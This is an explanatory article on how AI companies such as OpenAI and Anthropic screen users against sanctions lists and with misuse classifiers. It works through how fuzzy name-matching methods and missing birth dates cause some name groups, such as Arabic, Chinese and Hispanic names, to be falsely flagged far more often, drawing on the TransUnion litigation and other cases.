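# Unequal errors when AI companies screen users for sanctions and misuse risk

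## What do AI companies check about their users, and what counts as an error?

User screening is the set of checks a company uses to decide who may open or keep an account. Banks compare their customers' names with official lists, and governments do the same with airline passengers. Companies that offer AI systems to the public now make similar comparisons and also check what people type. The most important lists here are sanctions lists, which name people and organisations with whom the law forbids business. The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps one such list. AI companies also try to keep out people who would use a model for fraud or hacking, many of whom appear on no list.

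Each of these checks occasionally stops a harmless user. Whether that happens more often to people with particular names, passports or languages depends on how each check works. For example, suppose Omar Khalil, a software developer born in 1988 and living in Lisbon, signs up with OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude).

### A name at sign-up

OpenAI screens new accounts against sanctions lists through Persona, which sells identity checks to other companies. Much of the public detail comes from an undated customer story that Persona published as advertising. The story is from April 2025 or earlier, because Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) quotes it.

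Persona says it screens over 99% of OpenAI's users automatically, across 225 countries and territories. Each check takes 18 milliseconds, compared with the 100 OpenAI had asked for, so a user would never notice it. OpenAI can send the remaining users to further verification or manual review. Persona does not state how many people took that slower route or how many OpenAI then refused. OpenAI had about 100 million active users when it was choosing a vendor, so even half a percent would have been 500,000 people.

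Screening software of this kind typically scores how similar two names are and treats a pair above a set threshold as a possible match. It can then confirm or dismiss the match with secondary identifiers (details other than the name), such as a date of birth. Jake Brill, who led product work for OpenAI's integrity team, told Persona that his team had to decide whether a partial name should count, which parts of a birth date had to agree, and what to do when the name and place matched but there was no birth date to compare. During the trial period, Persona adjusted these settings until the number of hits fell by more than 40%.

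That figure counts both correct and mistaken hits. The missing 40% could all be harmless people whom the earlier settings would have stopped, or it could include a few listed people whom the new settings let through. Persona does not give the original number of hits or the share that were correct. It also does not break the drop down by type of name, so we cannot tell whether people called Khalil benefited as much as people called Schmidt.

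### The exposed Persona code

On 16 February 2026 three security researchers, one of whom writes as Celeste, reported that Persona had accidentally left readable source code for this screening on a public test site. The code was in source maps, files that turn the compressed code a website sends to a browser back into a form programmers can read. According to *Discord distances itself from Peter Thiel–backed verification software* (Gioino, 2026), the researchers found 269 distinct checks in the files. Some compared faces with watchlists. Others looked for politically exposed persons (office-holders and others whom banks treat as a corruption risk) or searched for "adverse media" (unfavourable news coverage) in 14 categories, including terrorism and espionage.

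Persona disabled the site 24 minutes after its security team heard of the report. In *Post-incident review*, Persona's director of security, Harris (2026), wrote that the files held no customer data, only code that any visitor's browser downloads. He conceded that the company had lacked a clear rule for test sites. Rick Song, Persona's chief executive, told Gioino that the 269 checks are options and that no client necessarily needs them all.

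For ChatGPT users, the more interesting find was a server named openai-watchlistdb. Public logs of security certificates show that it had been running since November 2023. Song described it as a very simple service in emails published in full in *the watchers, pt. 2* (Celeste, 2026). He wrote that it compares a name, birth date and country with public sanctions and warning lists, and that it stores nothing, handles no photographs and does not search for politically exposed persons. The logs confirm the server's existence and age, but not how it works. For that, we have only Song's word, though he gave it in writing and knew that Celeste would publish it. While the exposed code is good evidence of what Persona can sell, it is weak evidence of what happened to any particular ChatGPT user.

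Even if Song is right, it is unclear how many lists Khalil's name is checked against. The customer story advertises more than 100 sanctions and warning lists, while Song's email mentions only OFAC's, in brackets. The software uses three details about him, but many men share a common name, and some of them also share a country and a birth year.

Other Persona clients can turn on a face comparison to settle such cases. Song said it runs only if the client has opted in, the person has consented, and the other details have already matched. The software then compares the person's face with public photographs of the listed individual. Song argued that this can only help, since its purpose is to dismiss wrong matches. That is true as long as the comparison is used only to clear people. If a reviewer also treats a resemblance as confirmation, a doubtful match will seem convincing when the person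 merely looks like the listed individual.

### Location and identity documents

OpenAI also checks where a new user is. Anyone who tries to sign up from outside its list of supported places gets the error message discussed in OpenAI's *Why can't I sign up due to "unsupported country"?*. OpenAI warns that anyone who uses its API from such a place may be blocked or suspended. Under its Supported Region Policy, Anthropic may warn users, suspend them or terminate their access. Khalil has no trouble in Lisbon, but he might during a long visit to relatives.

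Fewer people go through identity verification, which checks a government document and often a selfie. OpenAI introduced it in April 2025 for organisations that wanted its advanced models, saying that a small minority of developers deliberately broke its rules. By October 2026 the company could ask for verification before giving access to various products, features or models. The rules in OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* require an original, unexpired government document with a portrait, and a matching selfie if OpenAI requests one. Businesses may also go through "compliance or risk screening", which OpenAI does not explain. Applicants who fail keep the access they already had. However, OpenAI does not manually override results or give further details about individual decisions, so someone wrongly refused cannot find out why.

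Ordinary users can face the same demand. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* says the company occasionally asks for a government ID and makes no exceptions when it does. OpenAI can deactivate accounts that fail to complete verification. The strictest rules apply to Daybreak, OpenAI's programme that gives security specialists a version of its models with fewer refusals, which is not available in every region. In its November 2026 guidance, OpenAI admitted that it had mistakenly removed Daybreak access from some individual accounts while correcting a technical fault in its verification process. The people affected had to apply again, with no guarantee of approval.

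Anthropic, which also uses Persona, began asking some Claude users for identity documents in April 2026, according to Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026). Under Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, a user shows a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card and may have to take a live selfie. Persona keeps the images, and Anthropic's staff can view them when reviewing an appeal. A user whose photograph is blurred or whose card has expired gets several attempts and can then write to the company.

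A new privacy policy followed on 8 July 2026. It covers only consumer accounts, according to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, and allows Anthropic to collect a facial geometry template, a set of measurements taken from the face. In SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026), a company spokesman said this concerned only a small subset of users, whose accounts Anthropic had flagged but not banned. The help page also mentions access to certain capabilities and "routine platform integrity checks", so Khalil could get a request without having done anything to prompt it. Verification can also go badly for people with valid documents. In October 2026, Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) reported complaints that users were banned immediately after showing Russian passports.

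### From a flagged message to a ban

Once Khalil has access, the checks shift from his identity to his messages. A misuse classifier is a model that flags likely rule violations in users' messages or behaviour. Anthropic builds its classifiers from Claude, using special instructions or extra training. According to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), several can run at once during a conversation, each for a different type of harm. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, last updated in May 2026, lists classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal material.

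A flag usually has little effect on the user. OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* describes a warning or a blocked answer as the typical result on ChatGPT, and a ban as rare. In cybersecurity work, the system may also pass the request to a different model. This can happen even to users OpenAI has approved for Daybreak, if their request is ambiguous or looks like offensive security work.

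Human reviewers check accounts after software flags them. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes trained reviewers who look at a flagged account alongside the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time, because an automated signal can miss the context. A ban notice that a Claude user gave to journalists describes a similar process, in which automated systems found many signals of rule-breaking and a team then confirmed them. Tech Times UK cautions that nobody has verified the notice. If it is authentic, the reviewers have a heavy workload, since Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026.

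Companies do ban harmless people. At the start of December 2026, Google restored the account of an AI developer it had wrongly banned. TechSpot's *Google expands SMS verification after developer gets wrongfully banned* (2026) reported that the company would use text-message verification more.

### Four ways to shut out a harmless person

If Khalil loses his account at one of these steps despite having done nothing wrong, the cause may be a false match, meaning he is not on any list but the software mistook him for a listed man with a similar name. A more accurate comparison would have prevented the error, and either OpenAI or Persona could correct it.

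A mislisting looks the same to Khalil but has a different cause. In this case, the software correctly matches him to an entry on the list, but a government should never have listed him or should have removed him since. Neither company can correct the list, and US law would still forbid OpenAI from serving him while OFAC lists him.

In a rule-based exclusion, the company turns Khalil away because a rule covers his country or nationality, not because it has mistaken him for someone else. Whether this is an error depends on what one thinks of the rule. More accurate software would not help him and might shut him out more reliably.

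The remaining possibility is a mistaken misuse flag, where a classifier, a reviewer or both read harmless work as a breach of the rules. In August 2026 a developer described such a case on OpenAI's forum, in a post titled *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*. The developer said OpenAI's enforcement had treated an export tool as cyber abuse, when the tool let users and administrators move account records between the developer's own systems. This is one person's unverified account, but the confusion is easy to understand, because code that copies account records in bulk looks much the same whether its author owns the records or is stealing them.

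Users seldom learn which of the four has happened to them, and they need to know because each calls for a different remedy. Statistics can be unclear for the same reason, since a total of bans or of successful appeals can mix all four.

### Two ways of counting errors

People often confuse two measures of how often a check goes wrong. The false positive rate is the share of harmless people who are flagged, and precision is the share of flagged people who were rightly flagged. The invented counts below are for a name check on a million sign-ups, ten of them from people on a sanctions list.

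| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the list | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Not on the list | 1,000 | 998,990 | 999,990 |
| Total | 1,009 | 998,991 | 1,000,000 |

The check wrongly flags 1,000 of the 999,990 sign-ups who aren't listed, a false positive rate of 0.1%. But only 9 of the 1,009 people it flags are listed, a precision of 0.9%. Listed people are so rare among the sign-ups that even a tiny error rate among everyone else produces far more false matches than correct ones.

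Song's emails suggest that real screening looks much like this. He wrote that more than 99% of the hits Persona's clients get on sanctions lists and lists of politically exposed persons are wrong, which puts precision below 1%. In notes on the exchange, Celeste calls this a 99% false positive rate, but that would mean the software flags nearly every harmless customer, which would be unworkable for a bank. Song's figure covers all of Persona's clients, including those that screen for politically exposed persons. OpenAI does not, so its precision could be higher or lower.

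A misuse classifier can have a low error rate per conversation but a high one per person. Khalil signs up once, but he may have a thousand harmless conversations in a year. If a classifier wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a thousand, and each flag is independent of the others, the chance that it flags him at least once that year is 1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 63%. The chance rises with the number of conversations, so heavy users are the most likely to be wrongly flagged.

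Neither number, calculated over all users, shows which people are most affected by the errors. Suppose that 50,000 of the harmless people in the table have names close to a listed one, and that they receive 900 of the 1,000 wrong flags. Their false positive rate is then 1.8%. For everybody else it is about 0.01%, some 170 times lower, and the average is still 0.1%. To find a gap like that, a company has to calculate the rate separately for each group of names. Song did give one figure on how the errors cluster. He wrote that across all of Persona's clients, the 20 list entries that cause the most wrong hits account for more than 40% of the total, so a large share of wrong hits affect people who resemble one of those 20 entries.

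## Why does name matching flag some names more than others?

According to Song, 20 list entries cause more than 40% of wrong hits, which suggests that false matches cluster around particular names. This happens because the software has to allow for small spelling differences, since a listed man may spell his name differently from the official who typed it. As a result, it also matches other people with similar names.

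### Scoring two names

Software normalises names, or reduces them to a common plain form, before comparing them. In *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, Huyut (2026) converted every name to lower case, replaced accented letters with plain ones and removed punctuation. These steps turn "KHALIL, Omar" into "khalil omar".

The software then scores the similarity of the two names. *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?* (Allen and Hatfield, 2025) describes the usual methods. The simplest is edit distance, the number of single-letter insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one name into the other. Suppose a sanctions list includes someone named Umar Khaleel, another way to spell Omar Khalil's Arabic name in Latin letters. Turning "omar khalil" into "umar khaleel" takes three edits: replacing o with u, replacing i with e, and inserting a second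 e. The longer version has 12 characters, counting the space, so the similarity is 1 − 3/12, or 0.75.

Jaro-Winkler counts the letters that two words share at roughly the same position. If they share *m* letters, all in the same order, and have lengths *a* and *b*, the basic score is (*m*/*a* + *m*/*b* + 1)/3. Each matching letter at the start, up to four, then adds a tenth of the gap between the basic score and 1. Khalil and Khaleel share five letters, so their basic score is (5/6 + 5/7 + 1)/3 = 0.849. Their first four letters match, which adds 40% of the gap and raises the score to 0.910. Omar and Umar share three letters but not the first, so they get no bonus and stay at 0.833. The average for the two parts of the name is 0.87.

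Other methods ignore word order. Token sort alphabetizes the words of each name before comparing them, so "khalil omar" and "omar khalil" are identical. Token set compares the words that both names share separately from the rest, and gives a perfect score of 100 if every word of the shorter name appears in the longer one. A user named Omar Khalil therefore scores 100 against a listed Omar Hassan Khalil, although nothing suggests that the user's middle name is Hassan.

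Phonetic codes group names that are supposed to sound alike. Soundex, the best-known code, keeps the first letter, drops the vowels, and gives similar consonants the same digit, so Khalil and Khaleel both become K440. GOLDPoint Systems' *Soundex and Name Matching*, a manual for bank software, describes converting both the customer's name and the sanctioned name to these codes before a search. Soundex fits English surnames but can group other names oddly. For example, Hassan, Hussein and Hogan all become H250.

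The table compares Khalil's pair with three pairs of different names. *Through the Fairness Lens* (Shahbazi, Danevski and colleagues, 2023) reports the two Huangs as a real mistake by one of the matching programs tested. The scores are simple calculations with the formulas above, with the parts averaged for Jaro-Winkler and the hyphen ignored.

| Pair | Same name? | Edit distance | Jaro-Winkler | Same Soundex code? |
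|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omar Khalil / Umar Khaleel | Yes | 0.75 | 0.87 | Surname only |
| Qingming Huang / Qing-Hu Huang | No | 0.71 | 0.92 | Surname only |
| Abdulrahman / Abdulrahim | No | 0.73 | 0.94 | Yes |
| Hassan / Hussein | No | 0.57 | 0.77 | Yes |

Jaro-Winkler rates the two Huangs as more alike than the two spellings of Khalil's name. The Huangs share a surname and the first four letters of their given names, while Omar and Umar differ in the first letter, and the formula gives the most weight to the start of a name. Abdulrahman and Abdulrahim score higher still. Many Arabic men's names begin with *Abd* ("servant of") followed by one of the names of God, so they get the full bonus for a shared beginning that hardly distinguishes them.

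### Choosing a match threshold

The company then picks a match threshold. At 0.85 on Jaro-Winkler, the software would flag Khalil as Umar Khaleel but also confuse the Huangs. At 0.90, it would miss Khalil's alternative spelling and still confuse the Huangs. No threshold on this score would catch the alternative spelling without also confusing the Huangs.

OFAC's *Sanctions List Search Tool* describes a free public tool that runs Jaro-Winkler on the whole name, runs Jaro-Winkler and Soundex on each part, and shows the higher of the two results. OFAC added another algorithm in January 2021 and advised users to repeat any tests they had done. Only the name affects the score, so a man born in 1988 gets the same result as his namesake born in 1950. OFAC does not recommend a threshold, so users choose one based on their own assessment of their risks.

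Commercial and open-source products suggest settings. Most customers of one Thomson Reuters product choose 80%, according to the company's *DPS Search Engine*. OpenSanctions, which combines sanctions lists from many governments into one database, sets its default at 0.7, and its *Tuning the matching algorithm* suggests 0.8 or 0.85 for users who want fewer false matches. These numbers are not comparable because each belongs to a different formula.

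Allen and Hatfield found that the common scores are poor at distinguishing harmless variations of a name or address from similar but different ones. They paired organisations' names and addresses with examples of each, and on average both kinds of pair scored about the same. They left out people's names because these have many transliterations, so their test does not show how much better or worse the scores would do on Khalil.

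### A group's false match rate

Once a company has set the formula and the threshold, each possible name either clears the threshold against some entry on the list or does not. A group's false match rate follows from how many of its harmless members have names that do:

F<sub>g</sub> = Σ<sub>n</sub> s<sub>g</sub>(n) · h(n)

Here s<sub>g</sub>(n) is the share of harmless people in group *g* who have the name *n*, and h(n) is 1 if that name reaches the threshold against at least one list entry and 0 if not. If a group's only flagged names belong to 1.2%, 0.5% and 0.3% of its harmless members, the group's rate is 2% before anyone checks birth dates.

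The formula has no term for a person's conduct, ethnicity or religion. A company can apply the same threshold to everyone and still flag groups at very different rates, because common names and the names on government lists both vary by group.

### Whose names governments list

Foreign policy largely determines which names get onto the US list. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reports in *Sanctions by the Numbers* (2026) that the Trump administration added 1,322 persons (individuals and companies) in 2025. Of these, 215 were Chinese and 155 Iranian, and Chinese, Iranian and Mexican persons together made up about 39%. Only 74 were Russian, whereas the Biden administration added roughly 1,500 Russian persons a year between 2022 and 2024. Most of those earlier entries remain in force, so the list still contains many Russian names.

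Each new entry sets h(n) to 1 for the listed name and for similar names. A harmless Iranian developer can therefore become more likely to be falsely matched because OFAC sanctioned a network of oil traders, even if neither the developer nor the software has changed.

Shahbazi and colleagues tried to measure the effect of over-representation directly. They built an artificial no-fly list from US criminal records, with 52% Black and 48% white people, and compared it with a made-up passenger list that was 20% Black and 80% white. They misspelled some of the names on purpose. With one neural matcher, 31% of the matches it returned for Black passengers were wrong, against 22% for white passengers. Among the four other neural matchers, the smallest gap was 20% for Black passengers against 18% for white passengers, and the largest was 19% against 5%.

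The simpler matchers in the test made no mistakes for either group, so over-representation alone did not cause errors. The researchers also gave every matcher a field for race, which ordinary name screening does not use and which would make two Black people look more alike to the software. The experiment shows that a biased list can lead to unequal errors, but its numbers do not apply to real screening.

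### How many people share a name

Name matching wrongly flags a larger share of people in communities where full names are less varied. Suppose a government lists one person from a community with 100 equally common full names. About one in 100 harmless members has the listed name. In a community with 10,000 equally common names, about one in 10,000 does. The first community's false match rate is a hundred times higher, even though each community has one person on the list and the software matches only exact spellings. When names are not equally common, the expected rate from listing one randomly chosen member is the sum of the squares of the names' shares of the community, so a few very common names can account for most of it.

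Muslim men's names come from a limited set. According to Muslims in Britain's *Arabic Language, Personal and Organisation Names*, nearly all have a religious root in the Prophets, the Companions of Muhammad, adjectives in the Qur'an or the *Abd* names. Women's names draw more on dialect and other languages.

In many Arab countries a full name includes the father's and grandfather's names, which would help tell people apart if they always appeared. But people often give only two names when they sign up for a website. If a list entry has four names, including those two, token-set comparison gives a perfect score.

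Smith, Sesodia and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSanctions Pairs*, found an extreme case on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons. Two men on the list are called Khalid Mehmood, but they have different fathers, different national identity numbers and addresses in different cities, Lahore and Attock. A rule-based matcher that OpenSanctions had used scored them at 0.98, almost the maximum. Neither record contains a birth date, so a company screening a harmless Khalid Mehmood in Pakistan could not rule out either man if it knew only the customer's name, birth date and country.

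More than four in ten South Koreans have the surname Kim, Lee or Park, so many pairs of people already match on surname before the software compares their given names. Chinese surnames are also few compared with the population. Chinese given names are varied when written in characters, but much of that variety disappears in pinyin, the standard way to write Mandarin in Latin letters, because different characters often have the same spelling and tone marks are usually left out. For example, Zhang Wei can be a man's name or a woman's, written with different characters, but the two names are identical on a list that has only the Latin version.

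Shahbazi and colleagues also compared Chinese and German names, using lists of computer science professors. They introduced random spelling errors and tested whether 11 matchers could still identify the same person. All 11 had lower precision for the Chinese names. For the neural matcher that confused the two Huangs, 77% of the matches it declared for Chinese professors were correct, compared with 94% for German ones.

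However, the researchers had deleted 80% of the non-matching pairs that included a German professor. That left fewer chances for a false match, which raises precision for the Germans whatever their names are like. The gap therefore reflects both the similarity of names and the deletion. The confusion between Qingming and Qing-Hu is real, but the experiment does not show how much more often such errors affect Chinese people.

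Software can compensate for common names by treating a match on a rare name as stronger evidence than a match on a common one. ComplyAdvantage, another screening company, gives a matching name more weight the rarer it is and also factors in year of birth, according to its *How the Search Algorithm Works* (2026). Plain edit distance and Jaro-Winkler compare only letters, so they give a match on a common name like Khalid Mehmood as much weight as an equally close match on a rare one.

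### How many ways a name can be spelled

Arabic script usually leaves out short vowels, so anyone writing an Arabic name in Latin letters has to supply them, and several spellings are correct. OpenSanctions' *More than a Technical Problem* describes how the organization's staff gave up looking for one "true" form of each name and accepted that a person can have several equally valid ones.

Persian uses a version of the Arabic script, but its pronunciation differs. The name that Arabs usually write as Hussein is Hossein in Iran, and one common Iranian surname appears as Rezaei, Rezaee and Rezai. Iranians have fixed family names, so chains of fathers' names matter less for them than for Arabs.

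Russian letters convert to Latin ones more regularly, but there are several conversion systems. Sergei and Sergey differ by one letter and score 0.93 on Jaro-Winkler. Yuri and Iurii are both ordinary versions of the same name, but they have different Soundex codes because their first letters differ. Russians also have a patronymic, a middle name formed from the father's given name. When a form omits it, the software lacks a detail that could separate two men called Sergei Ivanov.

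The Korean surname Lee can also be spelled Yi or Rhee, and Park can be spelled Pak. A Zhang Wei from Beijing may write his name with the same Chinese characters as a Cheung Wai from Hong Kong, where spellings follow Cantonese pronunciation. Software that compares only Latin letters will probably miss that connection while matching the Beijing man with every other Zhang Wei.

Spanish names rarely need transliteration, but they are hard to match because many people have two surnames, one from each parent, and often leave out the second. Token-set comparison treats a customer who signs up as José Martínez as a perfect match for a listed José Antonio Martínez García, and for every other listed person whose name contains both words.

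To test how spelling differences affect screening, Huyut, who works at a bank in Istanbul, created 12,200 fictional customers and compared them with 7,103 entries for people on the British and EU lists. Some customers were listed people with altered names, such as Abd al-Rahman in its Turkish form, Abdurrahman. With token-set comparison and a threshold of 85, the software found every listed person whose name was unchanged, 90.5% of those with Turkish spellings of Russian and other Cyrillic names, and only 69% of those with Turkish spellings of Arabic names.

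These missed matches may not help people with Arabic names, because a bank that is legally obliged to find listed people will try to find the missing 31%, and the obvious ways of doing so also flag more harmless people. When Huyut added a language model that compares names in several scripts, the share of Arabic names found rose from 69% to 74%, but the number of harmless customers with at least one alert also rose, from 135.5 to 176.6 per 1,000 screened. A real bank would have far fewer alerts, because many of the fictional customers were deliberate near-copies of listed people, but the 30% increase still illustrates the tradeoff.

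A bank can also add each known spelling to the list as an alias instead of lowering the threshold for everyone. More names then have h(n) = 1, mostly in communities whose names have many spellings.

### What a birth date can and cannot correct

Suppose two groups each have a million harmless users. If 2% of group A and 0.1% of group B have names that clear the matching threshold, there will be 20,000 false matches in A and 1,000 in B. Almost all of these would disappear if the company could also compare a reliable secondary identifier.

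The company then compares birth years. If the users' and listed people's birth years are spread evenly over 33 years, a harmless user has the same year as a listed namesake about 3% of the time, so the check removes about 97% of the false matches in both groups:

| | Group A | Group B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless users | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | |
| Name clears the threshold | 20,000 | 1,000 | 20 to 1 |
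| Still flagged after the birth-year check | 600 | 30 | 20 to 1 |

The check has kept 20,370 people from being flagged, most of them in group A, but a member of A is still 20 times as likely to be wrongly flagged as a member of B. So a lower overall hit rate, such as the one OpenAI got during its trial of Persona, does not show that the gap is smaller.

In Huyut's experiment, a rule that dismissed alerts when the birth dates conflicted reduced the number of harmless customers passed on for investigation from 135.5 to 24.4 per 1,000. Huyut used only list entries with at least one birth date, but real lists also include entries without one. For example, the UN Security Council's *United Nations Security Council Consolidated List* (2026) gives "na" as the date of birth of Gedo Hamdan Ahmed, a commander of the Rapid Support Forces in Sudan.

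Around 2010, the chairman of the UN committee for al-Qaeda and Taliban sanctions said that about a third of the 513 names on its list lacked information such as a full name or a birth date, according to Deccan Herald. The committee's review (UN Security Council, 2010) included an annual check of entries without enough identifying details. Databases of politically exposed persons have similar gaps. OpenSanctions warns that many of its entries for office-holders lack exact birth dates or full given names.

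If an entry has no birth date, the software cannot use one to rule out people who share the listed person's name. It can either flag everyone with that name for review or let them all through, including the listed person. Under the policy Huyut tested, an analyst needs clear evidence of a difference to dismiss an alert, so the harmless namesake goes on to an investigator.

Checking birth dates changes the ratio between the groups if missing dates are more common among the entries that one group's names resemble. Suppose that 40% of group A's 20,000 false matches are with entries that have no birth date, but only 5% of group B's 1,000 are. In A, the check cannot clear those 8,000 people and fails to clear 3% of the other 12,000, which is 360, leaving 8,360 false matches. In B, it cannot clear 50 people and fails to clear about 29 of the other 950, leaving 79. The check cuts the total number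 of false matches by about 60%, from 21,000 to about 8,440, but raises the ratio between the groups from 20 to 1 to about 106 to 1.

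## Whose names have sanctions and no-fly screening wrongly matched?

People with Muslim or Spanish names appear most often in the public record of false matches, which consists of lawsuits, complaints, surveys and copies of the lists. Nobody knows how much more often the software flags them than it flags other people, because no bank, airline or government appears to have published false positive rates by name group. The closest measurement comes from the maintenance of voter rolls.

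### A measured gap in Wisconsin's voter rolls

Like sanctions screening, cleaning a voter roll means deciding whether two records describe the same person. Wisconsin compares its registered voters with other government files, such as driver's licence records, to find people who seem to have moved, and sends each of them a postcard. In *The racial burden of voter list maintenance errors* (2021), Huber, Meredith and colleagues counted mistakes using special poll books, which list the voters who did not answer the postcard and are available to researchers on request. Anyone in those books who voted from the old address had almost certainly not moved.

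At least 4% of the people in the books were wrongly flagged, and minority voters were twice as likely as white voters to be among them. The 4% is a minimum because the method misses wrongly flagged people who did not vote. If wrongly flagged minority voters had lower turnout than wrongly flagged white voters, the real gap was wider. Wisconsin does not record voters' race, so the researchers estimated it.

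These are shares of flagged people, so they describe precision. Calculating a false positive rate also requires knowing how often the state flags each group. Suppose 8% of its flags on minority voters and 4% of its flags on white voters are wrong. If it flags 10% of each group, it wrongly flags 0.8% of minority voters and 0.4% of white voters. If it flags 15% of minority voters instead, the first figure rises to 1.2%, which is three times the figure for white voters rather than twice.

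The Wisconsin case is good evidence that automatic record matching can make more errors for one group than another. It is weaker evidence about the effect of shared names, because a voter can also be wrongly flagged as having moved after registering a car at a relative's address. Sanctions screening is also harder, because it looks for a small number of listed people among millions.

### TransUnion's false alerts

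The most detailed public account of one company's sanctions screening comes from a lawsuit against TransUnion, one of the three largest US credit reporting agencies. Much of it is in *Ramirez v. TransUnion LLC* (2020), a decision by the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court based in California.

TransUnion began selling OFAC alerts in 2002. If an applicant's name resembled one on OFAC's list, the lender saw a warning on the first page of the credit report. Another company, Accuity, supplied the matches. Its software compared only first and last names and accepted near spellings, so a Cortez could match a Cortes. TransUnion required a second identifier, such as an address or birth date, for every other kind of record it collected, including tax liens and bankruptcies. It left OFAC alerts out of its usual accuracy procedures because it believed credit-reporting law did not cover the alerts.

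Sandra Cortez sued TransUnion in 2005, after a false alert delayed her car purchase for hours. In 2010 another appeals court upheld the verdict in her favour, pointing out that TransUnion could have compared birth dates. OFAC officials complained that October that a product without basic checks "can create more confusion than clarity". TransUnion then began requiring an exact match of first and last names, which cut its false positive rate from about 5% to about 0.5%, but it still ignored birth dates.

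The judges did not define that rate. TransUnion could not show that any of its alerts had ever been correct, so nearly all of them may have been wrong. The 5% and 0.5% therefore make sense only as shares of the people it screened, meaning one person in 20 before the change and one in 200 after it.

Sergio Ramirez went to a Nissan dealership in Dublin, California, in February 2011 to buy a car with his wife. His credit report carried the warning "INPUT NAME MATCHES NAME ON THE OFAC DATABASE", although TransUnion had supposedly softened the wording to "potential match" three months earlier. The report named two men on the OFAC list, Sergio Humberto Ramirez Aguirre, born in 1951, and Sergio Alberto Cedula Ramirez Rivera, born in the 1960s. It gave Ramirez's own middle initial as L and his birth year as 1976. Anyone comparing the birth dates could have dismissed both matches, but the salesman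 refused to dismiss them and told Ramirez he was on a terrorist list, so his wife bought the car in her own name.

When Ramirez asked TransUnion for his file, it sent him a copy without the alert. The next day, the company told him in a separate letter that he was a potential match, but not how to dispute it. He cancelled a family trip to Mexico and consulted a lawyer. TransUnion removed the alert after he wrote to the company.

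He later sued on behalf of everyone who had received a similar letter between January and July 2011, a class of 8,185 people. TransUnion had falsely flagged all of them, along with others who never received the letter because they hadn't asked for their credit file. In those seven months, TransUnion sent reports on 1,853 class members to potential lenders and sent no reports on the other 6,332 to anyone outside the company.

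A jury awarded each person $984.22 in statutory damages and $6,353.08 in punitive damages, about $60 million in all. The Ninth Circuit ruled that all 8,185 people could recover but reduced the punitive damages, bringing the total to about $40 million. TransUnion appealed again.

In the U.S. Supreme Court's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote for the majority that a person can sue in federal court only over a concrete harm, such as damage to reputation. The 1,853 class members whose reports had gone to other businesses met that test. The other 6,332 did not, even though TransUnion had linked their names to the sanctions list in the same way. Only Ramirez himself could sue over the confusing letters. The vote was 5–4, according to SCOTUSblog's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez*, and three other justices joined Justice Clarence Thomas's dissent. The settlement covered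 only people whose alert had reached a third party, or who could show that it had, according to ACA International, a trade association for debt collectors.

In a brief supporting Ramirez, the UC Berkeley Center for Consumer Law and Economic Justice (2021) and two other organisations argued that TransUnion had probably sent out each person's report at least twice between February 2010 and December 2013. If so, the 6,332 had suffered the same harm as the others, but outside the seven months that counted. The ruling makes court records a poor guide to how many false matches occur, because people whose false match never left a company's files now have little reason to sue in federal court, and most will never learn of the match.

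Neither court broke down the 8,185 by ethnicity. The brief argued that name-only matching harms people of colour most. First, it said, Hispanic surnames dominate OFAC's list, and nearly a quarter of the people on it came from Mexico, Venezuela or Colombia. Second, Hispanic Americans have less varied surnames. In the 2010 census, a quarter of them shared 26 surnames, and 16.3% had one of the ten most common.

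This is a good reason to expect a gap, but it does not measure one. TransUnion's software also required first names to match, and the brief cites only preliminary research on how first names cluster. The tenfold drop in errors may not have narrowed the gap, because requiring exact matches clears people whose names only resemble a listed one but still flags people who share a listed person's first and last names. Such people are most common in groups whose full names vary least.

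### Complaints from ordinary customers

Other companies were making similar mistakes. Sinnar's *The OFAC List* (2007) collected cases for the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights of the San Francisco Bay Area, which represents people of colour and immigrants. In one case, Tom Kubbany was trying to buy a first home in northern California, but his credit report linked him to a son of Saddam Hussein because his middle name was Hassan. Kubbany was born in Michigan and was 30 years older than the listed man.

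In the Sacramento area, Western Union withheld $50 for three days from a man whose first and middle names were Mohammed Ali. An employee told him it was because he "had a Muslim name". A Phoenix couple could not complete their house purchase because the husband's first and last names, both common among Latinos, matched an entry with no birth date or birthplace. The title company did not know how to clear him and asked the couple what to do.

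Employees sometimes make wrong matches that better software would not prevent. When a couple in Roseville, California, tried to buy a treadmill on credit, a bank representative said they would have to wait 72 hours because the husband's first name was Hussein, and cited Saddam Hussein. Hussein is a common first name, and the husband's full name matched nobody on the list. Sinnar also warned that some businesses might drop a flagged customer without checking the match, and that a rejected tenant or job applicant might never learn why.

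Blue Cross Blue Shield of Michigan, a health insurer, provided one of the few totals. It checked its employees, patients and health care providers against the list and got about 6,000 false positives and no true matches. Sinnar doesn't give the number of people checked or the names of those flagged, so false positive rates can't be compared between groups.

The US Treasury kept no count of complaints. The Lawyers' Committee sued for the department's records, and a court-ordered release revealed at least 30 further cases of people asking OFAC for help, according to The New York Sun's *Consumers Are Caught In Terror List Tangle*. In Fox News' *Debate Revived Over Private Use Of Terror Watch Lists*, the Treasury accepted that mistakes can happen but argued that the list was worth keeping because it had cut off money for terrorism.

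A few dozen cases can show that wrong matches happen and how, but not how often they happen to one group compared with another. A civil rights organisation that serves immigrants will hear from immigrants first, and someone called Robert Brown with the same trouble might have complained elsewhere or not at all.

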